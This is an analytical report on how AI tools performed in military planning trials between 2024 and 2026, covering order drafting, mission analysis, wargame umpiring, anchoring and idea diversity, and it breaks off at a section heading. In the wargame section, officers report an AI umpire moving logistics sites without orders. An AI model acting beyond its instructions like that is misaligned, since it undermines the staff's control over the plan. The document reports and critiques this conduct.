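For the island relief force, the first weakness could be serious. A minesweeper that makes 12 knots needs 75 hours to cover 900 nautical miles. A language model that estimates from similar texts might write "about two days", which would sound just as plausible. The staff would then schedule the transports to arrive more than a day before anyone had cleared the mines.

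According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the underlying model in a second War College game, on July 18, 2025, was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The May game may well have used the same model. In July, Donovan's first plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and add that the technology has already moved on. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the findings are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

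They are still a useful guide to what a deployed system may do. Donovan did not improve after the May game, according to Wilcox and Pfaff, because the programme that paid for its licences could not pay for further development. A headquarters can therefore still be using a system with an old weakness long after a newer model has overcome it.

These are also weaknesses that engineers can fix. The DASH 3 tools worked out fuel, timing and routes, the kinds of calculation that Donovan got wrong. A designer can connect a language model to a calculator and a route planner, or give it lookup tables. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how instructors at one military college taught students to tell the model to use "missile-math tables" when it estimated the chance of a kill. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* reports that War College researchers have also been working to make a model's outputs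 deterministic, so that the same question always gets the same answer. This would make mistakes easier to find, though the model could still give the same wrong answer every time.

### Later trials

Published results with newer tools are mostly about speed. In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions from the DASH series into one sequence, using tools from different companies. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and, a week later, completed five or six in that time with the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and gave no viability rate. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the vendor Scale AI advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time at two major U.S. commands,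 but this figure does not measure the quality of the plans.

The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026 and compared, in real time, crews' runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again gives no figures for quality. In it, Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to operational planning, but a simple viability rate would be harder to produce because competent judges could disagree about which plans pass.

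### The missing comparison

Crews used the software in these experiments, and in DASH 1 and DASH 2 the Air Force compared their performance with and without it. But the error rates it published for those two experiments are for the software alone. The DASH 3 figures likewise describe people and the best tool separately. A headquarters would most like to know what share of plans are viable after a crew has reviewed the software's options, changed some and chosen one. That share could be higher than 97 percent if the crew caught the tool's mistakes, or lower if a tired crew rejected sound plans or spoiled them with its own changes.

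## At which steps of planning has AI helped staffs?

AI has helped staffs mainly with mission analysis, writing orders and wargaming. The evidence comes largely from four American trials between 2024 and 2026, in which officers used language models for real staff work or close imitations of it. Conditions in these trials were closer to those in a headquarters than conditions in the Air Force's experiments were, but the measurements are weaker, and participants or instructors wrote most of the accounts. None of the four trials compared courses of action written by software with those written by people.

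| Trial | Who used the AI | What the AI did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Polk, April 2026 | The staff of an infantry brigade | Extracted tasks, drafted orders, posed questions | None, apart from officers' experience of other exercises |
| Marine Corps Command and Staff College, 2024–25 | A small number of students | Whatever the students asked of it | None |
| Army Command and General Staff College, mission analysis | Two students | Wrote a mission analysis brief | A staff of 14 students |
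| Army Command and General Staff College, wargame, November 2025 | Two groups of 16 officers | Umpired the game | Groups using ordinary methods |

### Orders and hard questions at Fort Polk

In April 2026, staff across the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a skilled resident enemy. The brigade wrote three complete orders in about 23 hours each, according to the three captains who described the exercise for the Modern War Institute.

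The staff began using AI when the division's order arrived. One tool listed the order's stated and implied tasks, along with its limits and deadlines. The captains say the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands the brigade, told reporters in June that it took under half an hour (transcript in Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). Another tool then produced a first draft of the mission analysis, so the operations officer could correct a draft instead of working from a folder of marked-up notes.

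The captains consider drafting orders from speech the most important use. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer stood at a map and described a defence aloud for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. Software also drafted timelines and synchronisation charts once the concept was settled. A staff normally spends a lot of effort keeping these documents consistent, because each change to the plan affects all of them.

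The brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions, which he took to the meeting where the staff fitted the parts of the plan together. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. This seems a fairly safe use of AI, since a staff can easily ignore a silly question. A silly line in an order is riskier because it may reach a battalion.

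The officers caught four kinds of error in the drafts:

- wrong unit designations
- phase lines, which units use to coordinate their advance, in inverted order
- plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order
- movement times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes

The captains warn that any of these mistakes could have led to a missed link-up or to units firing on each other. On the island operation, an hour's error could bring the transports to the harbour before their escorts. The section chiefs found the mistakes because they did not assume that a polished draft had been checked. But the captains do not report how many errors there were or how long the checking took, and they could not list any that everyone missed.

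The brigade used some of the time it saved to test its plans. Bell said the staff spent an average of just over four hours on wargaming. The battalions had their orders for the defensive battle 72 hours early, whereas brigades at Fort Polk usually publish theirs at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance begins. The battalions finished all their planned obstacles, added more and rehearsed, and the defence held.

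It is hard to say how much of that success came from AI. The brigade also brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, and the enemy never found its command posts. No similar brigade fought the same battle without the AI tools. The tools also ran on a reliable, unclassified network, which an enemy would try to disable.

### Mission analysis at two staff colleges

In the Marine Corps trial, a small number of student officers at the Command and Staff College could choose when to use a language model tool in four of the five planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. Chapa, a faculty member, and Cantu, a graduate, found from student surveys and the vendor's usage data that students used the tool most in mission analysis, when planners are still gathering ideas.

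Students also used the AI tool more outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found the tool's answers redundant. They also frequently asked others in their group instead, since it was natural to turn to the person across the table. Many had little experience with such tools and gave up in frustration.

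Chapa and Cantu give no usage figures, and frequent use does not prove that a tool helped. Mission analysis involves a lot of reading, which may be enough to explain why the tool was popular there. Students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers. They may have become more skilled, or they may have kept using it because it worked well for them from the start.

The finding about specialties is also a little worrying, because officers used the tool most where they were least able to spot its mistakes. At Fort Polk, specialists caught the errors, but an artillery officer filling a logistics post might well have missed a wrong fuel figure. A headquarters that uses AI to cover for a missing specialist still needs a specialist to check the result.

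Inexperience may be temporary. By February 2026, students at another Marine school, the Expeditionary Warfare School, were using AI tools they had built themselves in their main amphibious planning exercise, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction*.

The Army's Command and General Staff College tried to measure the quality of mission analysis directly. Fourteen students prepared a brief in the usual way while two others built AI agents to produce the same brief. One agent extracted tasks, limits and risks from the order, and another handled intelligence. A third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for comparing courses of action, and a fourth turned the results into slides. The agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

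Thad Weist, an instructor, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, report the results in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026). The pair with the agents took two hours, one for setting up and one for producing the brief. The human staff took "approximately 5 hours", though the listed parts (4.5 hours for analysis, half an hour for slides and half an hour for rehearsals) add up to 5.5. Even without the rehearsals, the staff spent 70 person-hours, against the pair's four. The saving is smaller than it looks, however, because the 14 students also learned the problem by working through it. Officers who receive a finished brief still have to learn the problem before they can plan well.

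The software's brief scored 60 percent equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on visuals. The intelligence part scored only 30 percent, because the agents could describe a map but not draw one. Weist and Kepley do not say who gave these ratings, and they describe no blind grading.

The scale also measured resemblance more than quality, because a score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product. Weist and Kepley thought the software's problem and mission statements were clearer than the human ones, but a strict rater would have to mark them down for being different. The 90 percent figure summarizes the text reasonably well, but 60 percent is closer to what a commander would have received, since planners need maps to develop courses of action. Better software could probably close much of that gap, as COA-GPT already draws its plans on a map.

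The missing risk assessment seems more serious than the missing maps. The students had not asked for it properly in their instructions, so the agents left it out. An omission is harder to spot than a wrong movement time, which a staff can check against a table. Staffs could compare each brief with the list of products that doctrine requires. This would catch a missing section, but not a risk left out of a section that was included.

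Another group at the college used AI because it had no intelligence officer. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how the students gave Anthropic's Claude 40 reports and asked which of five plans the enemy was following. Claude's final estimate was 60 to 65 percent for one plan and 30 to 35 percent for another. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's bridging equipment on one approach, and they left the disagreement unresolved to see what later reports would show. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan was correct, so the exercise shows that a model can keep track of a lot of evidence for a staff to debate, but not that it judges the evidence well.

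### AI as wargame umpire

On 12 November 2025, two groups at the Army college gave a language model most of the work of deciding what each move in a wargame achieved. Their scenario was a joint campaign to restore access to contested waters in the Indo-Pacific, which makes this the only one of the three college trials with detailed results from near the operational level.

The groups had spent three days developing their courses of action. For each turn, they entered every unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet. The model then produced 800 to 1,200 words on losses, supplies, new positions and what each side had learned. Officers discussed and corrected this text before starting the next turn. Each turn took 15 to 25 minutes.

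The two groups using the AI tool completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups using ordinary methods completed one or two. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written for Small Wars Journal by the instructors and students who built the tool, calls this a fivefold increase. If the two groups played separately, however, each averaged four and a half turns, or roughly two to four and a half times as many as the others. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, gives a different baseline of about two turns in a whole exercise day.

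In the sixth turn, the software found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics planners had missed. Software is well suited to this task, which involves adding up consumption by many units over long distances. The builders also report that the AI groups found 40 percent more risks and branches, meaning alternative ways the operation might develop. Some of that gain may have come from playing more turns, which would still be useful to a commander.

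The officers had to correct the umpire repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the size of missile salvos, and corrected its optimistic estimates of losses. They also stopped it from moving logistics sites without orders, and reminded it of the situation when the game exceeded its working memory. They discussed and checked its replies for only 60 to 90 seconds. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so unless the officers had read each reply beforehand, they were checking only parts of it.

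Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of experienced headquarters. The builders do not report how the same observers rated the other groups' plans, so this is weak evidence of what the AI added.

A separate wargame at the college suggests that an umpire's bias can come from how a staff describes its plan. Weist, Kepley and a fellow student report in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) that a prompt listing every friendly action in detail consistently produced results that favoured friendly forces. A shorter prompt, with only the main effort and key tasks, gave results the staff found more realistic. This was one small comparison, and the staff judged the realism themselves. It is still plausible that a model given a lot of detail about one side's good ideas will give that side too much credit.

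Instructors at the Army War College did more of the umpiring themselves. They decided the outcome of large battles, then had a language model estimate losses and write the reports (War Room, 2026). They still had to remove details the model had invented.

### What repeated runs can show

The builders of the November wargame say the model ran hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations inside each turn, making nine turns equivalent to 900. This claim deserves particular caution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws random numbers to settle uncertain events, such as whether a missile hits, and repeats the battle many times. The spread of results shows how much depends on luck.

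Language models are bad at drawing random numbers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked each of 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 standard probability distributions, one number per request. Ten of the models failed on every distribution. A model can call a separate program to draw the numbers, but the builders do not mention one among the five parts of their system. The model may therefore have written a plausible description of many runs without carrying them out.

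Even properly random runs share the same assumptions. If the umpire underestimates enemy missile salvos, it will do so in all hundred runs. Averaging the runs reduces the effect of luck but leaves the error from that underestimate about as large as in a single run.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly has a similar problem. By a standard formula, *N* answers with a correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent answers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on the balanced part of a test in which models judged whether answers were correct. At 0.50, ten answers are worth 1.8 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of answers is worth more than two. Answers about battles may be correlated differently,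 so these figures are only a guide, but a staff should not treat similar answers from repeated questioning as independent opinions.

Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined answers to difficult science questions, with 50 attempts at each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of attempts, that answer was wrong in 48 percent of cases. Newer models will do better on such questions, but the college's mission analysis agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1.

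Using a second model helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when any two models in one large collection of test results were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

Fixed rules make an umpire's rulings more consistent. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, replayed 378 actions from nine games with the same dice rolls. Rerunning an AI umpire changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when it could only adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the difficulty freely. The missile tables at the Army college probably helped in the same way. But Epstein measured only consistency, not whether the rulings were right, and a wrong number in a rulebook would make them consistently wrong.

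A staff can learn more by changing an input and running the game again. In the separate college wargame, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies, and the umpire left the friendly side with 75 percent of its strength. The staff thought this was too high. The umpire had assumed fully effective artillery and air support, while the staff had assumed weak support without realising it. The figure fell to 65 percent with weak artillery, 70 percent with weak close air support, and 55 percent with both.

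The reruns show that the umpire responded sensibly to changes in its inputs, but not that 75 percent was right, so Weist and his co-authors go too far when they say this proved the original logic was sound. Still, the staff learned that its plan depended heavily on air and artillery support, which is more useful to a commander than another hundred runs with the support unchanged.

### Should software create courses of action?

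The participants drew different conclusions. The Fort Polk officers want AI for extracting tasks, drafting and criticism, but kept it out of developing courses of action. Chapa and Cantu want planners to compare their work with AI output in every phase, with fixed checkpoints. The builders of the November wargame want AI to be the default for wargaming in every planning exercise at their college from 2026–27. The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT goes further and writes the courses of action itself. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) notes that AI experts and some in the military often promote this as a key use.

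Bell refuses because, he says, "large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space." Wilcox and Pfaff's trouble with Donovan's geography supports this. But neither Bell nor the captains report a test in which their own courses of action beat AI-written ones. The Army college also partly worked around the weakness by giving its model a map grid. Bell's objection seems sound for the tools his brigade had, but it may not hold for later ones.

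The captains' own reason, the commander's judgement of risk, would still apply if the software improved, but a commander can exercise that judgement on options that somebody else wrote. A better reason to have planners start without the machine is that seeing its options first might narrow what they think of.

But using AI in every step can also give a staff more to read. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Weist describes an exercise in which software played the corps headquarters above a staff of 61 students. Summaries in the exercise averaged 20 pages, but in earlier years they rarely exceeded three. Weist warns of products that are long but shallow. If every step adds that much reading, the staff will save less time than Fort Polk's officers did.

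The case for AI is therefore strongest where a staff can quickly check the output against an order, a table or its own spoken plan. For creating courses of action, these trials support neither a ban nor a requirement. A ban would also be harder to enforce than it sounds, because AI used earlier in planning can still influence the choice. In the mission analysis trial, the agents wrote the problem statement and proposed the criteria for comparing courses of action, which would shape the choice if a staff accepted both without much thought.

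## Do machine-generated options widen or narrow planners' thinking?

Machine-generated options can both widen and narrow planners' thinking. Software gives a staff more options than the staff could write alone, but those options tend to resemble one another, and the first one planners see can affect how they judge the rest. Most of the controlled evidence comes from non-military studies of product ideas, creative writing and airline flight planning.

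Planning needs what psychologists call divergent and convergent thinking. Divergent thinking produces many different ideas, including unexpected ones, and convergent thinking narrows them down to the ones that fit the task. A military staff mostly diverges when it develops courses of action and converges when it compares them. For the island relief, the staff might diverge by adding an airdrop or a landing on the far coast to courses A, B and C. It would then rule out the airdrop if the force had too few aircraft. If the staff converges too early, even the best course it has considered may be poor.

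### The case for cheap options

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, start from the idea that a search's success depends on its best result, because people can discard the bad ones. The best result improves with the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. If each option independently has a 5 percent chance of being excellent, the chance that at least one of *n* options is excellent is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 14 percent for three options, about as many as a staff usually develops, and 92 percent for 50.

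The researchers compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students might buy for under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each one. About 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from the model, seven times as many as came from the students. The model's writing style doesn't explain the gap, because customers rated the students' ideas about the same after software rewrote them in that style.

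The arithmetic holds only if the options are independent and somebody recognises the excellent one, and planners can't take either condition for granted. Fifty variants of three ideas give the commander roughly the same 14 percent chance as the three ideas alone. Recognising the excellent option is hard because a commander usually gets to carry out only one plan, whereas a company can test a product on a few customers before spending much on it.

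### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their later judgements. Researchers at the Army War College saw what they took to be an example in the game of July 18, 2025, which used a Pacific scenario. The players were officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which run the Army's forces across a whole region. After problems in the earlier game, the researchers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. The players asked it for a solution as soon as they were allowed to, then worked for half an hour with its plan, which overlooked limits on resources. Even after they had found the flaw, one player deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the episode.

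Staying with a first plan and defending it because a machine approved it seem to be separate problems. The first is anchoring, which also happens with human plans. The second, when the team has already found the flaw, is closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. With one team and no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the officers would have dropped a flawed plan of their own any sooner.

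A much older experiment did have comparison groups. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which storms threatened a flight's planned route. Ten pilots drew every alternative route themselves, while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each problem began.

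In the third problem, the automatic suggestion was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A route further west was safer.

| Number of pilots, out of 10 in each group | Drew every route | Could ask for a route | Got a suggestion at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: chose the computer's preferred route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
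| Problem 1: worked out routes both north and south of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Problem 3: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In the first problem, computer-generated routes clearly narrowed the search. The pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in to choose each leg, which showed them how close the shortest route came to the storm. Six of the ten left a wider margin from the storm. The pilots given the computer's route mostly looked at the whole map and correctly decided that the route was fine.

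The third problem had a more surprising result. The pilots with an automatic suggestion explored more than anybody else and still accepted the poor route most often. Several of them worked out the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and then took the computer's route by default. They didn't consider that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen. The suggestion seems to have given these pilots something to fall back on, which they judged less strictly than the alternatives. So a staff may look at several options and still be anchored to the first.

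The numbers are small, however. According to the abstract of *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' report on the same 30 pilots, one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, and if the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. The results for the first problem are much stronger. The pilots also met the problems in the same order, so the computer had already given them two good suggestions by the third problem, and some of their trust may have been reasonable.

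The computer's routes helped too. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who drew their own went south around a storm, into a headwind, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the wind map. All ten who received a suggestion went north.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) studied 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that an early suggestion influences both how people assess the situation and how they compare the alternatives. This matters to military staffs because the Marine students used their AI tool most during mission analysis, when planners are still working out what the problem is.

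### The triage trap

The pilots could at least draw another route. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) is more concerned about options that never appear on the screen. Talbert, a U.S. Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports the military's special operations command, uses "triage trap" for workflows in which AI determines which options reach the commander.

He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander can only approve or refuse what the software has let through. Suppose the developers of the relief force's software set it to drop any plan that reaches the garrison with less than two days' food left. Course B arrives on day nine of ten, so the software removes it. The commander weighs A and C carefully but never learns about B, which has the lowest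 expected losses. Telling this commander to be more sceptical of machines would not help much, since there may be nothing wrong with the two plans shown.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the other team, who left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera below more confident matches from elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The team could correct the mistake because it had kept the footage and had a reason to look at it again. To recover a discarded course of action, a staff would likewise need a record of it and a reason to revisit it.

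Human staffs filter options as well. A plans officer who presents three courses of action has usually rejected others, and the commander may never hear about them. The commander can ask that officer what the staff rejected and why, but can get this information from software only if its designers made it keep a record.

When software can generate options easily, filtering also becomes unavoidable. FOX-GA tested thousands of plans and showed its users only a short list. Most of the others were rightly discarded. No one, including Talbert, seems to have measured how often such a filter removes a plan that the commander would have chosen, so the triage trap is a plausible danger, but we don't know how large it is.

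### Many staffs, similar models

Options can also narrow across a whole force if many headquarters ask similar models for ideas and receive similar answers. In the product experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues, the average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, found that people working with AI also produced less diverse ideas. The difference was large, at about 0.86 standard deviations, but that estimate comes from only six results.

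*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) offers an explanation. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places when asked to think of a fitness product. A language model blends the knowledge of millions of people, and every new session starts from roughly the same blend.

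To test this, the researchers sorted fitness ideas into 28 categories, giving each idea one category for the kind of fitness, one for the psychological need and one for the type of product. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average. The first ideas from ten separate sessions with GPT-4o covered 8.7, and those from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, covered 4.2. The minimum is three, so the ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions produced nearly the same kind of idea each time.

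Within a single session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at almost identical rates. Like GPT-4o, people get stuck on their early ideas, but different people get stuck on different ideas. The danger of narrowed thinking therefore seems greatest when many headquarters each ask the same model for one plan. Similarly, Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ideas were much less diverse when each came from a separate session than when one session produced many.

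Buying models from several companies may make the options slightly more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026), an evaluation of prompts meant to make models more creative, found that models from different providers still converged on similar solutions, mostly digital ones. Terwiesch and colleagues were more optimistic, because a mixed pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763 for diversity, against 0.773 for the students' ideas. But the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.756, so mixing added very little. Mixing is more useful to a buyer who doesn't know which model to choose, because it reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. For example, o3-mini, which was not in the pool, scored 0.495 and kept proposing desk organisers.

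Asking for many more ideas also helps, but the gains are small. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance between a student's idea and the nearest AI idea fell by about 12 percent. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell by only 7 percent.

Instructions to the model can make a larger difference. Deng and colleagues gave each session the identity of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for libraries, and told the model to draft short titles and make them more distinct before writing anything out. The resulting ideas covered 240 combinations of categories, compared with 196 for ideas from the same number of people. Dong and Yakura (2026), however, found less diversity in a test of metaphor writing, reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large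 language models cannot simulate*. They built simulated writers from real participants' backgrounds, and every simulated group was less diverse than every human group. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and measures were different, and Dong and Yakura varied the model, the language and the output randomness but didn't add the redrafting step.

The same experiment suggests that the stage at which people use AI matters. The writers' work became more alike when AI supplied the metaphors, but when people thought of their own and used AI only to help explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those from people working alone. The Fort Polk brigade's officers worked in a similar way, developing the concept at the map and then using software to draft the order.

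None of these experiments involved military staffs, and they probably overstate how much variety a staff would lose. The human groups were made up of separate individuals, whereas officers have attended the same schools and read the same manuals, so their ideas probably vary less to begin with. Armies also encourage some sameness so that neighbouring units can predict each other's actions. Some of the lost variety may also have little value. In the product study, the further a student's idea was from anything the model had produced, the less customers wanted to buy it.

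Unlike a company's customers, however, an enemy tries to guess what comes next, so a plan can be valuable because it is unusual. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a force whose headquarters rely on common AI designs, and argues that such a force loses some of the variety of thought it needs to notice novelty, deception and surprise. The argument is theoretical, but the results on first ideas give it some support.

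### Can a language model have a new idea?

Some critics go further and argue that language models can't produce novel ideas at all. Wilcox and Metcalf say that a model learns patterns from existing text, so its answers are predictions from what has happened before. Command often involves unprecedented situations, and they cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern in them. Such situations require what Wilcox and Metcalf call abductive reasoning, or drawing a conclusion about something nobody has met before. In their view, a system built on past patterns can't do this, and better prompts won't help.

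Their main example is an exercise on July 1, 2025, in which Army officers training as strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The officers ended up with a much less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended, so its opening suggestion did not anchor them in this case. But they never discussed Taiwan, which was also missing from their papers, the scenario and Donovan's output. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

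A staff should worry about this failure, because a tool that only works with what planners give it will miss what they miss. But it is weak evidence about whether the software can suggest new ideas. Taiwan is one of the most discussed subjects in writing about China and the United States, so it appears many times in any large language model's training data. The officers failed to bring it up too, and they can presumably reason about the unprecedented. Wilcox and Metcalf also don't report anyone asking Donovan what the group had overlooked.

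Results since then have weakened the general argument. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (2026) in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The model could not have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable also showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

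These models may have only recombined known methods, as a defender of the original argument could argue, but much human mathematics does the same, and so do many military plans that historians call original. If recombining old ideas can overturn a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, learning from the past doesn't rule out a model producing a new plan for relieving an island.

### Enemies who adapt

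Tao also observed that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Mathematics differs most from command in this respect, because a model's failures do little harm when a proof can be checked. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI released papers in October 2026 with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That is a remarkable result in mathematics, but a commander with a list of plans of which 9 percent were brilliant would have no comparable way to find them before the battle, because a wargame is only as reliable as its assumptions about the enemy.

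A mathematical problem also stays the same while people work on it, whereas the value of a military plan depends partly on whether the enemy expects it. Suppose the relief force can land at the harbour or on a beach, and the enemy has enough troops to defend only one. The invented figures below are the force's chances of success.

| | Enemy defends the harbour | Enemy defends the beach |
|---|---|---|
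| Force lands at the harbour | 30% | 80% |
| Force lands on the beach | 60% | 20% |

A planning tool that treats the enemy's two choices as equally likely will recommend the harbour, where the force's chance of success averages 55 percent, against 40 percent at the beach. An enemy with a similar tool can work this out and defend the harbour, which cuts the chance there to 30 percent, while the beach would have offered 60 percent. If the commander instead chose at random, with a four-in-nine chance of landing at the harbour, the force would have about a 47 percent chance of success whatever the enemy did. Similarity between machine-generated options is therefore more dangerous for a military force than for a company, because an opponent who can run a similar model can predict its first suggestion.

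Software can calculate that mixture too, if somebody gives it the right figures and a complete list of the enemy's choices. A capable enemy will try to make both wrong. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side used decoy artillery and misleading movements to draw strikes away from its real forces, and the other side lost around half of its own forces. He doesn't say that AI chose the targets in those exercises, and decoys have always fooled people too. But when a model ranks targets or plans by familiar signs, the enemy has specific signs to imitate.

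In the simulated air attacks by Huang and colleagues, plans did much worse against a better-prepared defender that had learned to predict flight paths. Predicting flight paths is a much narrower skill than deceiving a staff about where the enemy's main force is. We can't infer from the mathematical results of 2026 whether a model that can disprove a conjecture would see through such deception more often than experienced officers do.

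## Do officers trust machine recommendations too much or too little?

In the few experiments on this question, military personnel were more inclined to disregard machine advice than to follow it blindly. But the experiments used short tasks, such as identifying an aircraft or approving a strike, and participants never had to choose between plans.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A planner on the island operation would make the first by accepting a sailing time that the software had miscalculated, and the second by overlooking a minefield because the software gave no warning.

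Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster. This happened even in a task where the humans made nearly twice as much error, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* discusses one explanation, which is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they treat a machine's mistake as proof that it doesn't work but blame a person's mistake on circumstances.

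Researchers disagree on what counts as algorithm aversion. As *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better choice, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Under the looser definition, an officer who refuses advice from software of unknown quality can seem biased, even though the refusal may be sensible.

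The same officer can both accept wrong advice (automation bias) and reject right advice (algorithm aversion). Suppose software makes ten recommendations, eight good and two bad, and a tired officer accepts half of them at random. On average, the officer rejects four of the eight good ones and accepts one of the two bad ones. Telling this officer to trust the machine less would reduce the number of bad recommendations accepted but increase the number of good ones rejected. To reduce both errors, the officer has to get better at telling good advice from bad, either by checking it or by learning where the software tends to fail.

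People may also lean different ways on different subjects. The Marine Corps students, for instance, consulted AI more outside their own specialties.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

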